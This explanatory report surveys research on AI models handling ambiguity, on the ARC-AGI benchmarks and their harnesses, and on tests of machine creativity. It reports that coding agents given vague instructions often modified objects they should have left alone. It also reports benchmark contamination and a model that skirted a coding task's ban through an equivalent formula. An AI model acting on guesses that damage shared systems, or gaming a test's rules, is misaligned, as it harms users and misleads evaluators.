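After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. This training, called instruction tuning, can make a model rule out interpretations of ambiguous text that it previously allowed.

Mo and colleagues showed this by having models translate Chinese sentences into English 50 times each. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before instruction tuning, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters chose the first meaning in 40% of its translations and the second in 42% (the rest were mostly poor translations). The 14-billion-parameter version chose the second meaning in 86%. After instruction tuning, the smaller model chose the first meaning every time, and the larger one chose the second every time.

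Across the whole collection, instruction-tuned models also varied their translations much less than the untuned versions. Tuning did not reduce the number of parameters, so model size cannot explain the change. Losing some of that variety was an improvement, because the untuned models' translations were slightly worse on average. But a user who gets the same translation 50 times cannot tell from them that the phrase has a second meaning.

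Sometimes people want a statement to be ambiguous. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* using Dixit, a card game with dreamlike pictures. One player, the storyteller, chooses a card and gives a clue. The other players each add a card that might fit the clue, then guess which card is the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some players guess correctly and others don't, so the clue must be neither too obvious nor too vague. For a picture of a woman in a cloak in a wintry scene, one person gave the clue "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*, and three of four players found the card. The model GLM-4.6V-Flash gave a more literal clue, "A woman in a long blue cloak".

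The researchers had six open models, with 9 to 35 billion parameters, write clues for the cards from 350 rounds that people had played online. Two other AI models rated the clues, after the researchers had checked their ratings against those of five human experts on 150 clues. When the prompt contained only the rules, GLM's clues were too specific in 93% of rounds and those of Gemma 3, the best model, in 28%, compared with 2% for people. The researchers then told the models to think about how other players would understand the clue and to prefer figurative language. With this prompt, Gemma's clues were about right in 98% of rounds, compared with 97% for people.

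Much of the gap was therefore due to how the models approached the task, and a few sentences of instructions nearly closed it for Gemma. Size did not explain the differences between models. The smallest model was the worst, but a model with 16 billion parameters did better with the basic instructions than three models with 27 to 35 billion. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the study does not show whether more run-time compute would help.

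Cultural references were a more persistent difference. People's clues relied on cultural knowledge in 43% of rounds, compared with only about 4% for the models, whichever prompt was used. The models may well have learned the song from *Frozen* without using it in clues. People also had an advantage because they chose their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, while the models had to use the cards they were given.

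Kommers and colleagues consider the objection that a much larger model, such as Claude Fable 5, would not have these problems. They accept that larger models could probably do this version of the task, given how well Gemma did. But they reply that the game can be made harder, for example by adding more cards, and they leave the question of how the ability changes with size to future research. This is reasonable for a study that introduces a new test, but the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

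### Asking or guessing

When context doesn't make clear what somebody wants, it is often best to ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) used 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to test whether models do this. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Asked to answer the questions instead, even the model that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

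This gap suggests that the models had learned to answer rather than ask, as Su and Cardie argue. But many of the models called a large share of clear questions ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% overstates how well they recognized ambiguity. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged them from asking questions. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, were already old by the time of the study.

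Newer tests use agents, which can do real damage by guessing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an outdated branch of a code project. Each task has 32 wordings, from a full description to something like "the old one" when several objects fit. The agents ran in isolated test environments and could act without approval. They were powered by Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 rather than the strongest models available.

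When the instruction named the exact target, agents that took action did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions, this fell to 9%, and in 75% of cases they changed something they should have left alone. They acted about as often when a mistake could have spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).

Agents asked a question in anywhere from 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. Much of this variation came from differences between models, but the harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 11% in another called OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering it as a ready-made action. The model already had the ability to ask, so this roughly threefold increase did not require more training compute.

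Stronger models may ask better questions about unclear requests. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a coding model based on GPT-5 asks whether "organize" means sorting a list, while weaker models ask less useful questions or make risky assumptions.

People also act on the wrong target. Ji and colleagues based one group of tasks on a 2017 accident in which an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted the live database while trying to clear a backup copy. Having agents ask more questions would not necessarily prevent such accidents, because people stop paying attention to the questions. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw.

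*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of frontier models. It adapts 100 software projects from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, played by another AI model that has the full requirements. The agent then builds the software without further help, and the result has to pass every test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. The weakest of the nine models managed 39%.

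For two of the cheaper models, the researchers also measured how much the missing information mattered.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Each column shows a single model, so the large differences within a column come from information rather than training compute. Both cheap models did better when given the full requirements than GPT-6 Astra did by asking questions. But more capable models learned more from their conversations. When the researchers quizzed the agents on what the client wanted, GPT-6 Astra scored 88% and GPT-5.6 Luna 72%. The models also differ in training methods and data, so this advantage is not necessarily due to computing power.

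The agents had instructions to clarify the requirements, so the test does not show how often frontier models would ask on their own. The test included no human freelancers for comparison. The simulated client was also more helpful than many real ones, because a second AI model checked every reply for accuracy and completeness. In the real conversations behind the projects, clients often took a while to explain what they wanted. On average, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation.

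## Working out the rules of unfamiliar tasks

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how well it performs a particular task. If two people become equally good at a new card game, but one needs three rounds of practice and the other three thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, at least at card games. A Go program is more like the second player, because it learns by playing huge numbers of games against itself.

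A test of the claim that machines mainly lack computing power has to use tasks that are new to the system and limit or count the experience it gets. Extra training compute allows any amount of practice, so a rising score on a familiar task doesn't show that the system has become a better learner. Chollet's tests, called ARC-AGI after the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are meant to meet these requirements.

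### Grid puzzles with a hidden rule

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of colored grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the color of the dot inside it. Solving the puzzles requires no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas about objects and geometry. Every puzzle is different, so memorized answers don't help.

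Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, despite years of growth in data and training compute, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the third version. Progress came from methods that adapt during the test. In 2024, a contest entry scored 53.5% by training its model further while it worked on the puzzles, and OpenAI's first reasoning models made their breakthrough at about the same time.

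The second version appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules, and people take about five minutes over each, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The average person scores 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version but only 3% on the second. People kept this lead for little more than a year at most. The ARC Prize Foundation's table of scores, *Results*, lists 89% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 models in September.

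By then the puzzles may have become familiar. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. Both were correct, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colors nor the name of the test. The Foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC-AGI data. It also described how a developer could prepare a model further without seeing the private puzzles, by having a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times. A model trained this way has practiced for the test, so a high score is weaker evidence that it can handle something new.

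### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The Foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practicing on the public ones would help less.

The system prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action, but does not define winning. The model then receives a frame as text, showing a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game changes only when the model acts, and after each action the model receives the next frame, sometimes preceded by a short animation.

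Suppose the first key moves a small blue block up by one cell. After a few more presses, the player knows that four keys move the block and that it cannot pass through gray cells. When the block touches a yellow cell, a shape in the corner rotates. A second shape at the top of the screen looks the same but faces another way, so the player guesses that the aim is to make them match. If the guess is right, matching them ends the level and a harder one begins, perhaps with two shapes that rotate together. Otherwise, the player has used some moves but learned something.

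Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that random play would almost never win. To keep the games different, they looked for pairs that one program could solve in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, since such games were probably too similar.

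The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/21 and the sixth 6/21, so a player who never finishes the sixth can score at most 71%.

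Because the maximum score for a level is above 1, high scores on some levels can make up for a low score on another. A model that reaches the maximum on the first five levels can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before a single key press without penalty, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computing it uses.

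### How well people play

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco (a later post gives 458). In 90-minute sessions, they played games they had never seen, with no instructions and only one attempt at each. Staff prompted them to finish each game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Everyone received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved.

About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation calls the test "100% solvable by humans" on this basis, which doesn't mean that a typical person could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players solved one game, while only 2 of 14 solved another. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings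 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

Some of those failures were probably due to impatience rather than a lack of ability. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only six minutes, and the bonus for persisting was just $5.

The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck there or earlier. On a hard last level, it may be the median for three or four people who were unusually good at the game.

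### From under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set, the 55 private games that the Foundation uses to test companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own system for managing memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

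Astra scored 98.6% in the OpenAI-style harness at the highest reasoning setting. In that setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

The Foundation had expected people to keep their lead in this respect even after machines could finish the games, because machines would need much more exploring. Programs that try moves by brute force still do, but the leading models tend either to get a game entirely wrong or to play it in about as many actions as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate agent on the public games. The agent failed 40 of 183 levels, but on the levels it completed, its median number of actions was 23% below the human baseline.

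Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a planned sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. When researchers also let it write and run code, it built tools as it went. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for fighting and another to predict where the patrols would move. A further program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. (The human testers had no such tools, so that run is not a fair comparison with people.)

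Whether all this counts as coping with novelty depends partly on what GPT-6 had practiced. It is unlikely to have memorized the games, because they were private, but OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of invented games in the same style, and the Foundation's account of the result does not rule this out. In March, the Foundation had argued that reasoning models do well only in fields that their training covers and where a program can check the answers. Astra's score is strong evidence against that view if it had not practiced on similar games, but much weaker evidence if it had.

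### Memory and reasoning effort

The Foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a long conversation instead of losing the beginning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
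|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Every row uses the same trained model, so the comparison comes close to testing the claim about computing. With poor memory, more reasoning usually helped, and going from low to maximum effort added 45 percentage points, though oddly, no reasoning did twice as well as a little. Better memory helped much more. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness, and it cost less.

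At the lowest setting there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain there probably came from keeping track of the game itself.

The right half of the table can't show how much reasoning would help on harder games, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The cost there fell with each increase in reasoning effort, from $23,457 to $17,332, perhaps because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves.

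OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of below 1% to three systematic errors in reasoning. This led OpenAI to look at how its newer GPT-5.6 Sol was playing. OpenAI agreed that the model seemed confused, but traced much of this to the harness.

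The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves with some brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 frames at most. A person under the same conditions would have to play from a list of their last few dozen moves, with hardly any memory of why they had made them.

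OpenAI changed one setting to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and another, called compaction, to replace old material with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it compared the same model on the same games, and the Foundation's later results for Astra are consistent with the improvement.

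Chollet accepted most of the argument. Quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers it fair to use general settings available to any customer, but not software made for this test. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of score, and for the newest models, the choice of score changes which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in one harness and 97.5% in the other.

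Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games in July, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones in September with much the same help. The model itself had improved a great deal in two months. The improvement could have come from training compute, data, methods or practice on similar games, and outsiders can't separate these causes. Both models also came from enormous training runs, so the experiment shows only what memory adds to a very capable model.

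### Software written for the games

Programmers can raise scores much further by building strategies into the harness. With a harness from Nvidia, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, more than six times its official result, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). The agent had to predict the result of every batch of moves, so each batch tested its understanding of the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far and then use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, although they reran low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better result.

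Nobody retrained the model in either case, so it already had most of the necessary abilities in July, when its official score was 7.8%. This is evidence against the idea that it was short of training compute. But people told it to form a theory, test it and revise it, and knowing to do this without being told is a large part of what the games are supposed to measure.

A harness can also overfit to the games its designers have seen. The Foundation showed researchers only three of the public games, asked them to build general harnesses, and then tested those harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The Foundation has also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, as a warning against trusting scores on those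 games.

The Duke result also bears on a second dispute, over whether perception is the main obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that it is, and that models struggle to see objects in a grid of numbers. Months earlier, the Foundation had argued that a model whose score can rise from 0% to 97% with the right strategy must be able to read the grid well enough. This is convincing for the game where the score rose, but it doesn't show that perception is good enough for the game where the model stayed at zero.

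### What a game costs

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. People received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and solved 42% of their attempts on the public games, so each solved game cost about $35 with the bonus included. Astra was therefore roughly ten times as expensive per solved game, though the gap is probably smaller on the private games, which people find harder. If the price of a given score keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman found on other tests, machines will be cheaper than people at these games within about a year.

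The Foundation suggests comparing energy instead. A brain running on 20 watts uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. But the price of using Astra also has to cover chips, buildings and staff, so comparing it with the cost of the brain's electricity overstates Astra's disadvantage. By either comparison, Astra learns a game from less experience than people need but costs much more.

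### A contest on small hardware

The Foundation's annual contest, ARC Prize, limits entrants' computing power and bars internet access, which rules out the leading companies' models. In the results announced on December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, as Faisal reports, and three other teams passed the 85% target. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that track remains unclaimed.

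Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes how one entry scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. The entry had twelve hours on four L4s, small Nvidia chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each. It used an openly available Qwen model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model would need 352 gigabytes, nearly four times the chips' combined memory. Frieder removed some of the model's experts (the alternative sub-networks inside each layer) and stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter. Further training helped the model tolerate the loss of precision.

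Several agents worked separately on each puzzle, writing programs that might express the hidden rule and testing them on the example pairs. Another agent then inspected and revised their answers. The example pairs provide a partial check, because a program that fails on them must be wrong.

On ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored 75.56% when given one larger chip and nine hours. It tested its ideas with short series of moves and kept files listing the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. It could reread these files when it ran out of memory for the conversation. Nobody trained the model on the test games. Frieder found no single component that explained the results and attributed them to many complementary choices in design and training.

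The system's four L4s can do about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, half of Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a human brain. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* puts the number of contest puzzles at 240, which leaves three minutes for each. People take about five minutes. By this estimate, the system was more accurate than the average person and used less computation per puzzle than a brain does in those five minutes. Carlsmith's range is very wide, so the true ratio could be quite different, but there is no sign that a lack of run-time compute held machines back here.

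*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the previous year's winner spent $0.20 per puzzle, or about $48 for 240 puzzles. Renting four L4 GPUs for twelve hours costs roughly the same. The best scores therefore rose from 24% to around 90% with little or no increase in run-time compute.

The entrants did start from much better models. The 2025 winner used one with 4 billion parameters, compared with 176 billion for Frieder's, and the smaller model's developers had already paid to train it. The contest entries therefore also depended on a great deal of training compute, which the contest's limits don't count. Some far smaller solvers, including a symbolic program with no neural network, also solve a fair share of these puzzles, which suggests that scale is not the only way to make progress on them.

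### What the games leave out

The Foundation called Astra's result a step change but did not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It noted that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format and that its games are deterministic and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal that the player can discover. Someone starting a new office job also has to work out unwritten rules, but colleagues may react differently to the same request on different days, and what counts as success may never become clear.

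A fixed goal also provides feedback, because completing a level shows the player that its theory of the game was good enough. The games are unfamiliar, but they don't stay ambiguous for long, because a player who is unsure which of two rules is right can usually make a move to find out. Poor players waste actions on moves that don't help them distinguish between possible rules.

The Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and, Faisal reports, aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The new test is meant to measure what its organizers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas, not just work out rules that a designer has hidden.

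## Originality and variety of ideas

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a solution that its designer already knows. A request for an original idea has no such solution, so researchers need another way to tell whether a person or a model has done well. Many of them start from the work of the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, like a library that lends out dogs.
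- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, like a new opening in chess.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, as composers did when they gave up writing music in a key.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Tests rarely check for historical novelty, because nobody can search everything people have ever thought of. Tests also tend to leave out transformational creativity, since an idea that breaks the old rules can look like a mistake to anyone who still applies them.

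### How researchers score creativity

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), people list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program scores the first seven valid words using embeddings, lists of numbers derived from the contexts in which each word appears. The cosine similarity between two words is near 1 if they appear in similar contexts and near 0 if they are unrelated.

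DAT score = 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity of the 21 pairs)

If "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8, that pair scores 20. If "cat" and "treaty" have a similarity of 0.1, that pair scores 90. Overall scores usually fall between 60 and 110.

In the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Researchers count the ideas and rate their originality, now often using language models trained on human ratings. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) cite one such model whose scores correlate at 0.81 with human ratings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found that automated raters tend to favor longer answers, but correcting for length changed the ranking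 of the models being tested very little.

Experts or members of the public usually rate stories and product ideas, but a computer can test code by running it. A program that looks original but doesn't work fails its tests, so nobody has to judge whether a strange idea is creative or just wrong.

### People and models on the same tests

Models passed the average person on tests of divergent thinking in 2023. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave the Alternate Uses Task to 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots did better on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state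 of artificial intelligence generative language models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 151 people, on average, on both tests.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models' DAT scores with those of 100,000 people. Some models beat the average person, but highly creative people were well ahead of every model. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, but a first version came out in May 2024, so it mostly describes the GPT-4 generation.

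*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) and found people slightly ahead on average. An early version, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reported that people also did better among the top scorers. This evidence is old too, since the early version dates from 2024.

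The strongest result for models comes from product design. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) had 140 people and seven models invent features for everyday products such as backpacks and cars. Some ideas had to borrow from a random source, such as a cactus, and others had to meet a user's need. About 1,000 other people rated the 2,800 ideas from 1 to 5. With random sources, human ideas averaged 2.93 for originality, while ideas from OpenAI's o3, the best model, averaged 3.83. Raters also found the models' ideas more useful on average, but less feasible.

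The raters probably weren't just responding to fluent writing, because o3 had rewritten all the ideas in the same style. Using o3 for this is a slight weakness, since it was also one of the models being ranked, but a pilot study without the rewriting ranked the models in the same order.

With random sources, the most original tenth of human ideas were as original as the models' most original tenth, but raters found them much less useful, by 0.81 points. One person, whose source was a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. People often borrowed how the source looked or felt, while models borrowed how it worked. For example, people suggested a backpack with a thorny texture to deter thieves, and a model suggested one that collects water from the air, as some cacti do.

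Domanti and colleagues got a less favorable result for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave 81 psychology students three minutes to think of uses for a shoe and another three for a fork, and ran GPT-4o in 81 separate chats. Two experts rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. The researchers then divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half.

| | Less creative students | GPT-4o | More creative students |
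|---|---|---|---|
| Average originality | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| Average of the three most original ideas | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.59 |
| Number of ideas | 12 | 44 | 19 |

GPT-4o scored between the two groups. But the researchers had used the same originality scores to form the groups, so any model close to the human average would have scored between them. In the first row, GPT-4o is only just above the less creative half.

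Domanti and colleagues also provide some evidence about whether creativity depends on connections. They mapped which words each group tended to produce together, for example when listing animals. The average path between two words was 3.3 steps on the more creative students' map, 3.4 on the less creative students' map and 4.4 on GPT-4o's. Psychologists associate short paths with creativity, but GPT-4o, which had the longest paths, was not the least original of the three. The maps show patterns in people's and models' answers, not the wiring of a brain or a neural network, so the result is only weak evidence about physical connections.

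### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because some comparisons use average scores and others use the best scores. Suppose a model's ideas average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and people's ideas average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas from each will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The best human idea will then score about 7.5 and the model's best about 7.25, even though the model's average is higher.

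Models seem to vary less than people. GPT-4o's average originality ranged from 1.93 to 2.07 across the 81 chats, while the students' averages ranged from 1.57 to 2.44. Part of this difference arises because an average of 44 ideas varies less than an average of 12 or 19. The comparison is also between 81 chats with a single model and 81 different people.

The number of ideas can also bias the comparison. Hubert and colleagues tried to prevent this by scoring only as many of GPT-4's ideas as each person had produced. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), a review, points out that GPT-4 had generated a much longer list first. Later ideas tend to be more original, so a sample from a long list has an advantage over a complete short one. The review also notes that the classic tests predate the models and may be in their training data, and it treats the measured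 lead as an upper bound.

Participants also differ between studies. Some researchers test students and others pay people online, and participants who don't care about the task may do badly for reasons unrelated to creativity.

A more basic problem with the DAT is that random answers can score well. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that none of the 15 models they tested scored higher than lists of nouns a program had picked at random from a large dictionary. Picking words at random takes no creativity, so a high DAT score is poor evidence that a machine is creative. The test may work better for people because they rarely answer at random. This problem weakens the DAT evidence on both sides, including the two largest comparisons.

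The kind of task also matters. Liu and colleagues think that their task favored models because it required some knowledge of many fields, and that poetry or humor might give different results. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### What larger models add

*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* tested whether larger models are more creative by comparing the DAT scores of 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Each model took the test 700 times. The benefit of extra size shrank as models grew. But since random words do so well on the DAT, this leveling off may reflect the limits of the test more than those of the models.

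In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used programming problems instead, which let them test Boden's first two kinds of creativity, combination and exploration, separately. For combination, GPT-4.1 merged programs from different fields into one, checked that it ran, and then wrote a problem that the merged program solved. For exploration, GPT-4.1 banned the technique used in the standard solution to an ordinary problem. If a model found another way, the next version of the problem banned that too.

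A program's novelty is its distance from a comparison program:

novelty = (1 − cosine similarity) + (1 − share of four-character sequences in common)

For exploration, the comparison is with a solution to the same problem without the bans. For combination, it is with the programs that GPT-4.1 merged. Each program then gets a creativity score:

creativity = novelty if the program passes its tests, and 0 if it fails

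A model's score is the average over all problems. A working near-copy with a novelty of 0.1 scores 0.1, and a highly novel program that crashes scores 0. When experts ranked a sample for creativity, their ranking correlated at 0.78 with the automatic ranking.

One problem was to print a table of temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius without loops, the usual formula or anything directly equivalent to it. The largest Qwen2.5 model replaced the loop with a function that calls itself, and the fraction 5/9 in the formula with 1/3 + 2/9. The new function does restructure the program, but 1/3 + 2/9 is the same number as 5/9, so using it arguably breaks the rule. The paper presents this substitution as a sign of deep understanding.

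*CreativeBench* tested six Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models wrote working programs more often, but the programs' novelty fell or leveled off. Their creativity scores therefore rose mainly because more of their programs worked. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues call this "convergence-by-scaling". They suggest that larger models learn the common solutions more thoroughly and return to them more reliably.

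They also concluded that scale helps combination more than exploration, because a larger model has more knowledge to combine but also tends more strongly toward the usual solution. Part of the evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better on combination but slightly worse on exploration. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within the Qwen family, because Google hasn't published Gemini 3 Pro's size and the model differs from the others in more than size.

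Reasoning had the opposite effect. It hardly helped with combination but clearly improved exploration, perhaps because a reasoning model can check its plan against the list of bans before writing the program.

There is a problem with the finding that novelty falls as models grow. The reported novelty is an average over all programs, including those that failed. A small model fails most of the time, so its novelty mostly reflects broken programs, which can easily be unusual. Dividing the creativity score by the share of programs that passed gives the novelty of the working ones alone. The paper reports the necessary figures for two models:

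| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Combination: programs that passed | 9.2% | 36.4% |
| Combination: novelty of all programs | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Combination: novelty of working programs | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| Exploration: programs that passed | 4.1% | 23.5% |
| Exploration: novelty of all programs | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Exploration: novelty of working programs | 0.36 | 0.72 |

On exploration, the stronger model's working programs were twice as novel as the weaker model's, a much bigger lead than in the overall average. On combination, the stronger model's working programs were less novel, although its overall average was slightly higher. The two models also solved different problems, so even these figures aren't a clean comparison. A better test would compare working solutions to the same problems across all six Qwen models.

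Nakajima and colleagues found a similar trade-off with words. In their version of the DAT, the ten words must differ from each other but still relate to a cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller models' words generally differed more from each other, while larger models' words were more closely related to the cue.

The words people listed were less closely related than those from many of the larger models. But the human sample was small, with 11 people writing 99 lists in total.

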